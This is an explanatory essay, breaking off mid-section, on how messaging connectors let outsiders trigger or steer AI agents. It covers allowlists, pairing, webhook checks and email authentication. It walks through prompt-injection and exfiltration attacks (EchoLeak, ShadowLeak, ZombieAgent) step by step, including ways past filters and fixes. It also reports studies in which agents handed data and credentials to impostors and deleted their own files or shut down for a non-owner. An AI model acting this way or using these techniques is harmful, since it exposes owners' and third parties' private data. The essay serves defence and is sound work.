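# Messaging Connectors and Autonomous AI Agents: How Outsiders Can Trigger an Agent, and What Is Lost When a Run Has No Caller

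## How a connector changes who can reach an agent

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools that can search files, run code, send mail or propose a change to a program. A connector is software that lets an agent receive input from, read or write to an outside service such as Slack (workplace chat), Gmail or GitHub (a site where programmers keep and discuss code). Claude Tag, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that operates in a company's Slack channels, where people give it tasks by typing its name. OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own machines, connects a language model of their choice to chat services, a memory and a scheduler.

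An ordinary chat assistant has no such links. A person logs in, types, and reads the answer in the same window. Other people's words reach the assistant only when the user brings them in, by pasting an email or asking for a summary of a web page. This already gives outsiders a way to reach the assistant, but the user chose to bring the text in and is there to see the response.

A *run* is one stretch of agent work, from the event that starts it (the *trigger*) to the agent's last action. The *caller* is the identifiable party who asked for the run. The *owner* is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and may change or revoke its permissions. An *outsider* is anyone the owner has not authorised to direct the agent, including someone who can post where the agent reads. In the chat window, the trigger is always a message from the user, who is also the caller.

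An agent in Slack can take instructions from more than one person during a run. In Anthropic's walkthrough of Claude Tag, an employee called Jordan mentions the agent in a 19-member channel and asks what is still open before a launch. Four minutes later a colleague, Sam, replies in the thread and asks for last week's vendor quotes as well. Sam never mentions the agent, but it adds his request to the work because anyone in the channel can steer a run by replying in its thread. To answer Jordan, the agent also reads 14 other threads, so the answer draws on old messages from an unknown number of people.

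### Three ways in

Jordan's message is the case closest to the chat window, because someone addresses the agent and the message starts a run. But Claude Tag may also answer a message that does not mention it, if the model judges a reply is warranted, so a person can start a run without meaning to.

The people who wrote those 14 threads reached the agent without asking it for anything, because it read their messages during a run that somebody else had started. Usually, many more people can reach an agent this way than address it directly. A Claude Tag run in a channel can read its own thread and the channel's history, and by default it can search the workspace's public channels, including ones that nobody has added it to.

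An agent can also start without anyone asking, when a timer goes off or something changes in a connected service. This is a *run without a caller*. Claude Tag has "routines" that start on a schedule, on a watch over a channel or on an event in a code repository. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. These runs are no less powerful than the ones people ask for. In Slack channels, a scheduled request reaches the company's systems under the same accounts as a typed one, according to Anthropic. The runs also take in other people's text from whatever they open.

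An owner will probably look first for the settings that control who may address the agent. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* calls this "trigger authorization" and distinguishes it from "context visibility", which covers whose quoted replies, thread history and forwarded material reach the model. By default, OpenClaw filters none of that material, so a stranger who is blocked from starting a run can still have their words reach the model when an approved person quotes them.

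Claude Tag has a similar gap. A company on the Enterprise plan can bar some employees from using the agent. If a barred employee replies in a colleague's thread, the reply still reaches the model, labeled as coming from someone who may not use the agent. Anthropic says Claude can read such replies as context and does not act on them. That may well hold nearly always, but a barred employee who can't make requests can still put text in front of the model.

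### An invented company and its possible senders

A hypothetical company has 40 employees and one agent. Three contractors from a design agency are guests in one of its public Slack channels ("public" here means open to all staff). The agent works in Slack, checks the customer support inbox every half hour and replies to what it can, and answers issues (bug reports and feature requests) in the company's public code repository.

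Suppose the company adds these connectors one at a time. The table shows how many people can get text to the agent through each one.

| Connectors in place | By addressing the agent | By writing something it reads in another person's run | Through a run that a timer or event starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat window) | 1 per conversation | Nobody, unless the user brings the text in | Nobody |
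| Slack, guests barred | 40 | 43 | Up to 43, if someone schedules a job that reads the channels |
| Slack, guests admitted | 43 | 43 | Up to 43, as above |
| Slack and support inbox | 43 | 43, plus anyone with the support address | Anyone with the support address |
| Slack, inbox and public repository | 43 | The same, plus anyone with an account on the code site | Anyone with the address or an account |

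The move from 1 to 40 means that 40 employees now write to the same agent, with the same tools, whereas before each had a separate conversation. All 40 may already have had chat accounts, so they are not necessarily new users.

In the row where guests are barred, 40 people can address the agent, but 43 can write text that it might read. Claude Tag's default is similar, since it is off in any channel that includes a guest. But an employee in another channel can ask it a question that makes it search the public channels, and going by Anthropic's description, that search appears to include guests' posts.

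The 43 people in the table do not all have equal power over the agent. If the company admits the guests under the setting Anthropic calls "Channel only", they can mention the agent and get an answer, but they cannot approve a request to use a tool. While they are present, the agent works without its memory or the connections and repositories it would otherwise inherit from the wider workspace.

The highest number in the addressing column is 43. The inbox and the repository do not change it, but they remove any upper limit from the other two columns. The table treats a new issue as an event. Its author starts a run, but may only have wanted to report a fault to the programmers and may not know that an agent is there. An owner who thinks of access as a list of people allowed to talk to the agent will count 43 and miss everyone else who can reach it.

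### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

Authentication means establishing who sent a message or request. Authorisation means deciding whether that party may have a given action done. Attribution means establishing afterwards which party caused an action. In a chat window, one login largely settles all three, which is presumably why people treat them as one thing.

A connector can authenticate a sender without establishing what that sender is authorised to do. Say one of the three guests asks the agent for a file of customer addresses. Slack can identify the account that sent the message, so the company's authentication is as good as Slack's own login. The company must still determine whether the guest is authorised to have the file, because a valid guest account does not entitle its holder to it. If the agent fetches the file, the file store's records will probably show the agent's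 account, not the guest's.

That last point depends on whose account the agent uses. In Slack channels, Claude Tag has a *service identity*, an account that belongs to the agent itself. Anthropic explains that the agent's code changes there appear on GitHub under the name of the Claude GitHub App, no matter who asked for them. In a one-to-one direct message, Claude Tag has *delegated access*, permission to act in a service as a particular user, and most of the work appears under that user's name.

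Shapira and colleagues found many failures of authorisation. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break a handful of OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and could be reached on Discord, another chat service. Each agent had an owner, but anyone else could write to it in the same places the owner did. When people who were not owners asked the agents to list files, run commands and hand over data, the agents mostly complied if the request did not look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash returned the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and when he asked for the contents, it sent the text of nine unrelated messages. Another agent, Doug, became suspicious when a non-owner asked for a meeting with its owner, but in refusing, it gave away the owner's private email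 address.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a reliable way to tell the people they served from the people they merely talked to. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive. The study doesn't show how often this happens, because it was designed to look for single counterexamples. Its agents also had unrestricted command-line access and no limits on their tools, so a company with tighter settings should expect fewer such failures, though how many fewer is unknown.

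### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. At the example company, an employee might ask the agent only for a summary of the inbox, but one support email could contain a complaint about a late parcel followed by an instruction to forward recent customer messages to an outside address.

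The attack works because a model receives the owner's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it. He distinguishes the attack from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something it should refuse. In prompt injection the user is usually the victim, and there may be no user if a timer started the run.

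The confused deputy is an older idea that concerns permissions more than text. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

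No check malfunctioned. According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. He could not find a good patch. Barring the compiler from writing in that directory would have blocked users who had every right to write there, and barring it from writing to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected.

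An agent with connectors is in the same position as the compiler, except that the requests it receives are much vaguer. It has the owner's permissions but takes instructions from whatever text it is working on, whoever wrote it. Prompt injection is one way to confuse such a deputy, but a guest can also do it without hiding any text, by simply asking for the customer file and getting it. OpenClaw's developers warn owners that if several untrusted users can message one agent that has tools, they share the authority the owner gave it.

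### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison's essay, prompt injection is most harmful when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then steal the data by planting an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to send it out. The essay lists exploits that researchers have demonstrated against more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the outward channel. The model would still follow the planted instruction, but it could no longer send anything to the attacker.

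A single messaging connector can bring all three ingredients at once, though people tend to picture a separate tool for each. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that an inbox is full of sensitive information, that strangers can write to it, and that an agent with full access can send mail. Many services also reset passwords by email, so an attacker who controls such an agent may get into other accounts.

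Slack is a milder version of the same thing. Its channels hold internal discussion, and the three guests can post in one of them and read whatever the agent posts there. An agent can also send messages to more places than its owner expects. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send across conversations and chat services, so text that arrives in one conversation can cause the agent to send a message in another, or on a different service.

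Willison describes an exploit that could let an outsider reach an agent through a code repository. It targeted GitHub's official connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models. An attacker could file an issue in a public repository, and an agent that read the issue could then look into private repositories and publish what it found in a pull request, a proposed code change.

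Removing one element of the trifecta prevents the theft. *Agentic Email* describes someone who gives an agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection, and has it save draft replies in a plain text file for a human to check. This removes the outward channel, but also much of the reason for having an email agent. The trifecta also covers only theft, not sabotage. Hardy's billing records, for example, were never sent outside. Sabotage requires only untrusted text and an agent with permission to delete or overwrite data.

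How worried the company should be depends partly on which model it uses. *Agentic Email*, from February 2026, mentions no major breach through an email agent, and newer models resist injection much better than older ones. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since replaced both. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so agents may have taken harmful actions more often than these rates suggest. The same page cites success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences once human attackers adapt to them.

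A 0.5% success rate is more worrying for an open support inbox than for an agent that only 43 known people can reach, because a stranger can keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance and the attempts were independent, 200 emails would give the sender about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists a trick once will often resist it again, so the true figure could be much lower, or higher if the sender learns from each reply.

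## Checking who sent a message

A connector can block strangers by checking who sent a message before the model reads it. The chat platform delivers each message with an identifier for the sender's account. The connector compares that identifier with a rule the owner has set, then either passes the message to the model or drops it. Repeated attempts and clever wording don't help a blocked sender, because the model never reads the messages.

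OpenClaw is worth examining closely because its developers document the rules in detail, and two groups of researchers have tested what agents built on it do once a message gets through.

### Direct messages

An OpenClaw owner picks one of four policies for direct messages on each chat service. According to OpenClaw, the default is "pairing", in which an unknown sender receives a code and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. "Allowlist" blocks unknown senders without offering them a code. "Open" accepts messages from everyone, but only if the owner also adds an asterisk to the list of permitted senders, so changing one setting by mistake should not make an agent public. "Disabled" ignores all direct messages.

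According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, codes last an hour, and each account can have at most three requests waiting. OpenClaw ignores further requests until one of the three expires or the owner approves it. The cap limits how many requests the owner has to review, but three strangers could presumably fill the queue and keep a real colleague out for an hour. Dismissing a request does not permanently block the sender.

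A code is most useful when it reaches the owner through a separate channel. If a colleague reads her code aloud across the office, the owner learns that the account belongs to that colleague. But the owner can also approve requests from a list on screen, after looking at the sender's ID and profile details, without hearing a code. An owner who approves "Maria from accounts" because of the name has checked only something the sender typed.

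Approval lets the sender write direct messages, but it doesn't admit them to group chats or normally let them control how the agent is set up. OpenClaw has a separate role for that, the command owner, who can change the configuration, restart the program and approve dangerous commands. If no command owner exists yet, the first person approved from the command line automatically becomes one, while the graphical interface offers this as a checkbox. Someone who tests a new installation by approving a colleague from the command line may therefore give that colleague control of it without noticing. Later approvals don't add more owners.

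Some chat services have looser defaults. On ClickClack, a workspace chat program, OpenClaw's agent trusts every member of the workspace by default, and its list of permitted senders is a single asterisk, which allows everyone. The protection this gives depends on how people become members. On a server that accepts any GitHub login, ClickClack puts newcomers in an isolated guest workspace. They join as normal members unless the operator has named an organisation whose members act as moderators. In that case, they start in a waiting room and can post three times a day. An agent connected to a guest workspace without moderators would, by default, take requests from anyone with a GitHub account.

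The software that checks senders can also have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in BlueBubbles, an optional OpenClaw plugin that connects the agent to Apple's iMessage. Before version 2026.2.22, leaving the list of permitted senders empty switched off both pairing and the allowlist, so the plugin admitted everybody. Most owners would expect an empty list to block all senders. GitLab's database of flaws in open-source packages lists similar faults in other optional plugins. The plugin for Twitch, a video-streaming site, did not enforce its list of permitted users, so if the owner had set no roles either, any Twitch user who could mention the agent could reach it. A voice-call plugin let unapproved and even anonymous callers reach the agent.

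### Groups and mentions

A group chat needs more rules because people there mostly write to each other. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, OpenClaw first checks whether the owner allows group messages, then whether the group and the sender are on the relevant lists, and finally whether the message mentions the agent. By default, it accepts only groups and senders that the owner has listed, and it requires a mention. On most services, a reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but an unlisted sender's reply still fails the list check.

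The owner can set groups to "open", which skips the lists but still requires a mention. OpenClaw's developers consider an open policy normal in a private room whose members the owner trusts, and recommend lists or mentions wherever strangers can join. Under this advice, the invented company would treat its staff-only channels differently from the one with the three design contractors.

A mention requirement keeps the agent from interrupting people, but it adds little security because anybody who can post in a room can type the agent's name. Some configurations also accept plain text such as "openclaw:" as a mention. If the owner turns the requirement off, OpenClaw treats every message from a permitted sender in the room as a request, unless a separate setting makes it treat unaddressed messages as background.

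Permissions on the chat platform can also determine who may direct the agent. In OpenClaw's *Discord access control*, an owner can admit direct messages from everyone who can see a particular channel. Whoever manages that channel's visibility then controls access to the agent, perhaps without knowing it. If OpenClaw can't look up a sender's permissions, it refuses the message. An owner can also open one Discord channel to any sender while keeping a short list of allowed senders for the rest of the server.

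Claude Tag depends on the platform in the same way, but its default is broader. Anyone in a Slack channel where the app has been added can address it. Anthropic provides a single setting that limits this to people in the company's Claude organisation.

### Starting a run and having one's words read

These rules control who may start a run. By default, they don't filter the quoted text, earlier messages or forwarded details that OpenClaw sends to the model with an accepted message.

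OpenClaw also keeps group messages that pass every check except the mention requirement, and gives them to the agent as background when somebody does mention it. The table shows how OpenClaw handles different messages by default.

| Message | Can it start a run? | Can the model read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message from a stranger | No | No, unless a permitted sender quotes or forwards it |
| Direct message from an approved sender | Yes | Yes |
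| Group message from a permitted sender, with a mention | Yes | Yes |
| Group message from a permitted sender, without a mention | No | Yes, as background to a later run |
| Group message from someone who is not on the list | No | Yes, if a permitted sender quotes it or it is in the thread history that OpenClaw adds |

Owners can narrow the right-hand column with either of two settings. One removes quoted and historical text by anyone who isn't on the list. The other does the same but keeps the single message that a permitted sender has explicitly quoted. The second seems a sensible compromise for a company, since the sender has at least chosen to show the agent that text, but it gives no protection if the sender didn't notice what the text contained.

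OpenClaw's developers don't consider it a security flaw when the model sees text from unlisted people. They class reports of this as suggestions for tightening a deployment, and want evidence that someone has crossed a boundary before they call it a vulnerability. That's a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it's less reassuring to an owner worried about prompt injection.

Approved senders can affect each other too. By default, OpenClaw puts direct messages from every service into one session, so that an owner can begin a task on a laptop and continue it on a phone. If two employees can both write to the agent, what one says in private becomes part of the agent's context when it talks to the other. The developers recommend a separate session for each sender, and OpenClaw's audit tool shows this recommendation when it detects several people writing. Separate sessions keep the conversations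 apart, but the senders still share one agent, and the developers advise people who might attack one another to run separate installations.

When pairing is on, a stranger's direct message never reaches the model. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* warns that this does not solve the problem, because an agent with only one permitted sender can still encounter hidden instructions in an email or web page that it opens for that person.

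### What each platform's identity proves

A rule about who can message an agent is only as reliable as the identifier it checks. Most chat services give each account a fixed number or code that the user doesn't choose, and a name that the user can change. On Telegram, once someone gives up a username, another person can take it. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, OpenClaw's Telegram allowlist could match on these usernames. If an owner had listed a colleague's username and she later changed it, a stranger could have gained her access to the agent just by registering the old one.

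OpenClaw now accepts only numeric IDs in its Telegram sender lists. If an owner types a username during setup, the program looks up the numeric ID and stores that instead. A username added later doesn't work and produces a warning. On Discord, OpenClaw ignores names by default, and the setting that allows them has "dangerously" in its name. GitLab lists a related weakness for Google Chat, where OpenClaw could match senders by email address as well as by their permanent ID. A company may give a former employee's address to a new employee, so an approved address can end up belonging to someone the owner didn't approve.

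A fixed ID shows which account sent a message, but not who was using the account. If an attacker steals an employee's password, the attacker's messages carry the right ID and pass every rule described so far.

The connector must also verify that the identifier came from the platform. Many services deliver messages by webhook, a web request that the service sends to an address on the owner's machine when there is a new message or other event. Anyone who finds the address can send a request in the same format and name any sender. Services therefore add a secret value or a cryptographic signature, and the connector should reject requests without it. According to GitLab, OpenClaw could accept unverified Telegram webhooks if the owner hadn't configured a secret. An attacker who could reach the address could forge a message under a permitted user's numeric ID, so replacing usernames with numbers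 would not have prevented this. OpenClaw doesn't use webhooks for Telegram by default, so this affected only setups where they had been turned on.

The BlueBubbles plugin had a subtler version of the fault. It accepted any request that seemed to come from the same machine, on the assumption that local traffic was safe. Many owners run a relay on that machine to receive outside traffic and forward it to the server. Requests from the internet then looked local, so the plugin accepted them without the password.

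Email has long had this problem because its original design lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Three later standards partly fix it. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. SPF checks a return address that readers normally never see, not the "From" line. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending side adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies with a key published by the signing domain. A valid signature shows that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) passes a message only if the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. It also lets a domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine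 or reject messages that fail.

SPF, DKIM and DMARC authenticate a domain but don't confirm who the person is, and senders can enter any display name they like. Anyone can open a Gmail account in the name of a company's team lead, and the messages will normally pass all three checks because they come from Gmail. A message from the company's own domain is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the employee is authorised to have the customer list. The agent may not even receive the results of these checks, because the mail server records them in the message's technical header, and a connector that passes along only the sender, subject and body leaves them out.

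### Rules for the model

Once a message reaches the model, the model has to decide how much authority to give its author. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for this. The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. The spec gives quoted text, attachments and tool output no authority by default, and the model should treat instructions in them as information.

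Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators", the businesses and individuals who build on the model, and then to users, though the order isn't strict. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but shouldn't simply follow them. The constitution also lets an operator give different powers to different users in the same conversation, so that one person might decide on a design and another on the budget.

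These rules rank positions in a conversation, and the surrounding software puts text into those positions. In the invented company's Slack channel, all 43 people write in the user position. The model can give the contractors less say than the finance director only if the owner has told it who has which powers and the connector labels each message reliably. GitLab's list has two cases where OpenClaw put text in the wrong position. A Slack channel's topic and description could end up in the system prompt, which holds the owner's standing instructions, so anyone able to edit the topic could have written text into that prompt. OpenClaw also recorded messages from one agent session to another as if a user had typed them, so the model could read them as direct instructions.

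A deeper problem, according to Shapira and colleagues, is that OpenClaw's prompt tells the model who the owner is but gives it no way to verify that the person writing is the owner. They consider this trivial to exploit, and their experiments give some support to that view.

### How the agents in *Agents of Chaos* treated other people's requests

The six agents in the study each ran on their own virtual machine. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one Discord server and used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Doug and Mira were on a second server and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Before the attacks began, the researchers had the agents find lab members' email addresses and send them greetings.

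The paper describes eleven cases where something went wrong and five where the attack failed. These counts don't show how often attacks succeed, because the team didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. The results also can't be used to rank the two models, since the agents that used them had different owners, ran on different servers and faced different attackers.

Most of the attacks used only conversation. Mira and Doug complied even with requests that served no purpose for their owner, such as finding a way to put a stranger's image online. The researcher who obtained the 124 email records from Ash first rejected each solution it offered for some lost emails, accused it of violating privacy and got an apology. He then asked for the table, and by that point the request looked like the practical way to settle a complaint.

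The agent Jarvis is the clearest example of what was missing. The researchers gave it a fictional owner, "Danny", and planted his social security number, bank account and medical details in ordinary emails. A researcher who was not the owner told Jarvis that his team would be working with it, cited a deadline and asked for a list of recent emails. Jarvis refused to give him the social security number in one of them, but when he asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number, the account and the medical details included. It had also left some emails off the list, but supplied them when he asked it to check again, 18 conversations in all.

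Jarvis seems to have refused the first request because of its sensitive wording, not because of who sent it. Checking the sender's authority would have stopped both requests, since someone with no right to Danny's mailbox has no right to the social security number or to the email that contains it. Making the model more cautious about social security numbers would not have stopped the second request, which succeeded without mentioning one.

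Ash came closer to a real identity check. A researcher whose requests it had already refused changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked his user ID, which had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange in that channel and accepted him as Chris based on his display name and manner. It complied with his request to shut down the system. It also deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, and changed its name and who had administrative access, all at his request.

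After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to impersonate Chris and told Ash that a man with an invented name was planning violence. Ash sent the accusation to its whole mailing list, and within minutes recipients were asking her what was going on.

Ash could read the user ID in both channels, but it didn't check it in the new one because it treated a display name matching the owner's as sufficient. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. This would probably have stopped the attack, but it still relies on the model to compare the IDs. A connector that compares them itself will do so in every channel, regardless of what the model has in memory. OpenClaw checks user IDs this way for its owner-only commands. But a plain-English request to delete files isn't one of those commands,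 so it goes to the model like any other message, subject to any limits the owner has put on the tools.

### Attacks that failed

The agents withstood some attacks that look more sophisticated. One researcher tried to make an agent spread malicious instructions to other agents, hiding them first in an encoded string and then in a picture. The agent decoded the string, read the picture and refused both times. The same researcher typed more than 14 variations of fake system commands and tags claiming administrator rights, and the agent replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Another agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even when a researcher presented it as a harmless technical challenge.

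Jarvis had given away Danny's details but repeatedly refused to change them. The researcher said the bank account number was wrong and urged it to edit the stored email directly, arguing that it had the technical access. The agents in these examples seem to have been better at recognising things that look like attacks than at noticing that a reasonable request came from the wrong person. That's only an impression from a few cases, but it also fits the cases where the agents failed.

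Doug and Mira also turned away a researcher who emailed them from his own address, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents asked for confirmation on Discord, and accepted a reply from Andy's account saying that it was still him. Shapira and colleagues call this check circular, because a thief in control of the account would have said the same.

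The criticism is fair, although it's hard to see what else the agents could have done. They had one trusted account and no other way to reach the owner. When the researcher offered photographs and personal knowledge as proof, Doug answered, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The reasoning was sound, but it would also have shut out the real Andy if he had lost his account. An owner who wants to regain access after losing an account has to set up a second means of identification beforehand.

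On another occasion, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira did it, though both used Claude Opus 4.6. They later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, where Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their file systems, and Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests. It's encouraging that one agent's caution could spread to another, but with a rule in a connector, both agents would have responded the same way from the start.

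### A false colleague by email

*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the data-security software company Varonis, tested an agent with a firm instruction to verify people, which the Discord agents lacked. Varonis built an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy to manage a Gmail inbox, which it filled with invented but realistic business material, including passwords and customer records. It ran the agent under a generic set of instructions and under a strict set that told it to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

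In the first test, an email from "Dan", supposedly the team lead, asked for access to a test system because of an urgent production problem. It came from an outside Gmail account rather than Dan's company address. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and login details for internal machines. It did this under both the generic and the strict instructions. Afterwards, Pinchy wrote in its reasoning trace that it had broken the rule.

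In the second email, which mentioned no emergency, the sender said he was preparing a presentation at home, couldn't get into the customer database and wanted that week's export. Pinchy sent him the records of 247 business customers, including contact details, contract dates and monthly revenue figures totaling about $1.28 million, again under both sets of instructions.

Varonis calls this "agent phishing" and separates it from prompt injection, which hides an instruction inside other material. These emails made a plausible request through a normal channel, and the only problem was who sent them. A filter that searches incoming text for suspicious commands would have little to find. The email standards would probably not have helped either, because the emails really did come from a Gmail account.

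Pinchy did much better against technical tricks. Under the generic instructions, a fake gift-card offer got it to open a malicious page, but it entered made-up details and eventually recognised the scam. Under the strict instructions, it blocked the attempt at once. In the last test, Varonis registered a malicious application that asked for access through Google's real login system. Pinchy checked where the login would send its data, judged the site suspicious and stopped before granting access. However, it visited the site to check, which Varonis considers a risk in itself.

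Varonis reports the outcome of each scenario without success rates, so its test, like *Agents of Chaos*, shows that such failures happen but not how often. Varonis also has a commercial interest in these failures, because it sells products to people who worry about them. Still, the two studies found a similar weakness using different models and channels. Adding a section on email safety to Pinchy's instructions reduced failures in the milder scenarios but did not reliably protect the credentials.

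In the first test, the sender's address was evidence that the email wasn't from Dan. A few lines of code could have compared it with the staff directory and withheld the passwords, however urgent the email sounded. The same rule would refuse the real Dan when he writes from his private account, but a company can probably tolerate that inconvenience. The rule wouldn't work for the support inbox, where nearly every legitimate message comes from an address outside the directory.

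## Messages the agent reads while working for someone else

An agent that handles a support inbox has to read mail from strangers, which gives an outsider a way to steer a run that an employee started.

Suppose Priya, who works in support at the invented company, asks the agent in Slack for a summary of the morning's mail. The connector finds her account ID on its list and starts a run. The agent calls its email tool, which returns the text of 30 messages. One is the complaint about a late parcel, with the added instruction to forward recent customer messages to an outside address. All 30 are now in the model's context (the text it works from), alongside Priya's request. If the model follows the instruction, it forwards the messages using the access it already had for her summary.

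The sender allowlist worked correctly here, since Priya was allowed to start the run. The outsider never sent the agent a request, so the connector had nothing to reject. The owner could add a second list of senders whose mail the agent may open, but in a support inbox this would keep the agent from reading customers' mail.

A log of the run would correctly name Priya as the caller. It would show that she made a request, and that the agent read the inbox and then sent an email. The outsider would appear only as one of 30 people whose mail the agent opened. Unless the log also links the sent email to the outsider's message, a later reader could easily conclude that Priya had asked for the email.

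Other connectors bring in strangers' text in less obvious places. *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, by PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, lists calendar invitation titles, comments on shared documents, and web forms that feed a customer database. Issues in a public code repository are similar. The best-documented attacks, though, came by email.

### Data that leaves through the user's browser

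Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but security researchers at Aim Labs developed *EchoLeak*, an attack that required an outsider only to send an employee one email, from any address. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

For the attack to work, the employee had to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot had to pick the attacker's email as relevant to the answer. The researchers therefore wrote a long email that covered many ordinary office topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the same instructions under each. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, but it missed these because they were worded as instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI.

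The injected text led Copilot to put an image in its answer, with the most sensitive information in its context added to the end of the image's address. When a browser loads an image, it sends the full address to the server that hosts the image. The browser loaded this image automatically, so the attacker's server received the data without a click. This is why Ravia calls the attack "zero-click", although the employee did have to use Copilot.

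Microsoft had tried to block this too. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but failed to remove those written in one particular way. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it without customers having to do anything. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

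Ravia compares Copilot to a program that runs with higher privileges than the person using it, which is close to Hardy's compiler.

### Data that leaves from the agent's own servers

In EchoLeak, the data passed through the employee's browser, where a company might have a chance of noticing it. *ShadowLeak*, a report by the network-security company Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT in which the data left directly from OpenAI's servers.

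The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to search the web. The attacker sent an email with instructions that could be hidden from a person, for example as white text on a white background. The user then asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. The agent found the employee's name and home address in a genuine email, added them to the URL of the attacker's server, and opened that URL.

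Radware's first attempts failed. The agent recognised a plain request for personal data as malicious, and it still refused when the researchers disguised the request. Later it treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. In the version that worked, the email presented the attacker's site as an official company system and told the agent to encode the data, supposedly for security. Radware believes the software handling the agent's web requests then received only a harmless-looking string. This version succeeded every time in repeated tests.

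Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, so it could no longer add a name to the end of one.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened them, unaltered, in the order that spelled out the data. The attacker could then read the data from the server's log. Again, the user had only asked for an ordinary task involving Gmail.

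OpenAI's rule cut the data in each request to about one character, but it left the channel open. An outsider who can see which of several options an agent chooses can learn something from the choice, even if every option is harmless in itself.

Radware also made the attack spread. The agent sent email addresses from the user's inbox to the attacker's server, which mailed the same malicious message to each of them. In another version, a file the user shared with ChatGPT planted instructions in its memory, where they could affect later conversations.

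OpenAI received the report on 26 September 2025 and fixed the flaw on 16 December. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* says that Radware didn't explain how OpenAI fixed it, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the fix covers more than this one technique. Companies couldn't easily have detected the theft themselves, because it produced no logs on the user's device and no traffic through the company's security tools, according to a Radware press release in KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*.

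### Code that runs before the warning

In the most recent case, an agent recognised an attack too late to stop it. The agent, Manus, can connect to Gmail and run code on a server. In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported on tests by the security company Salt Labs. The attacker only had to get an email into a connected inbox and wait for the user to have Manus process it.

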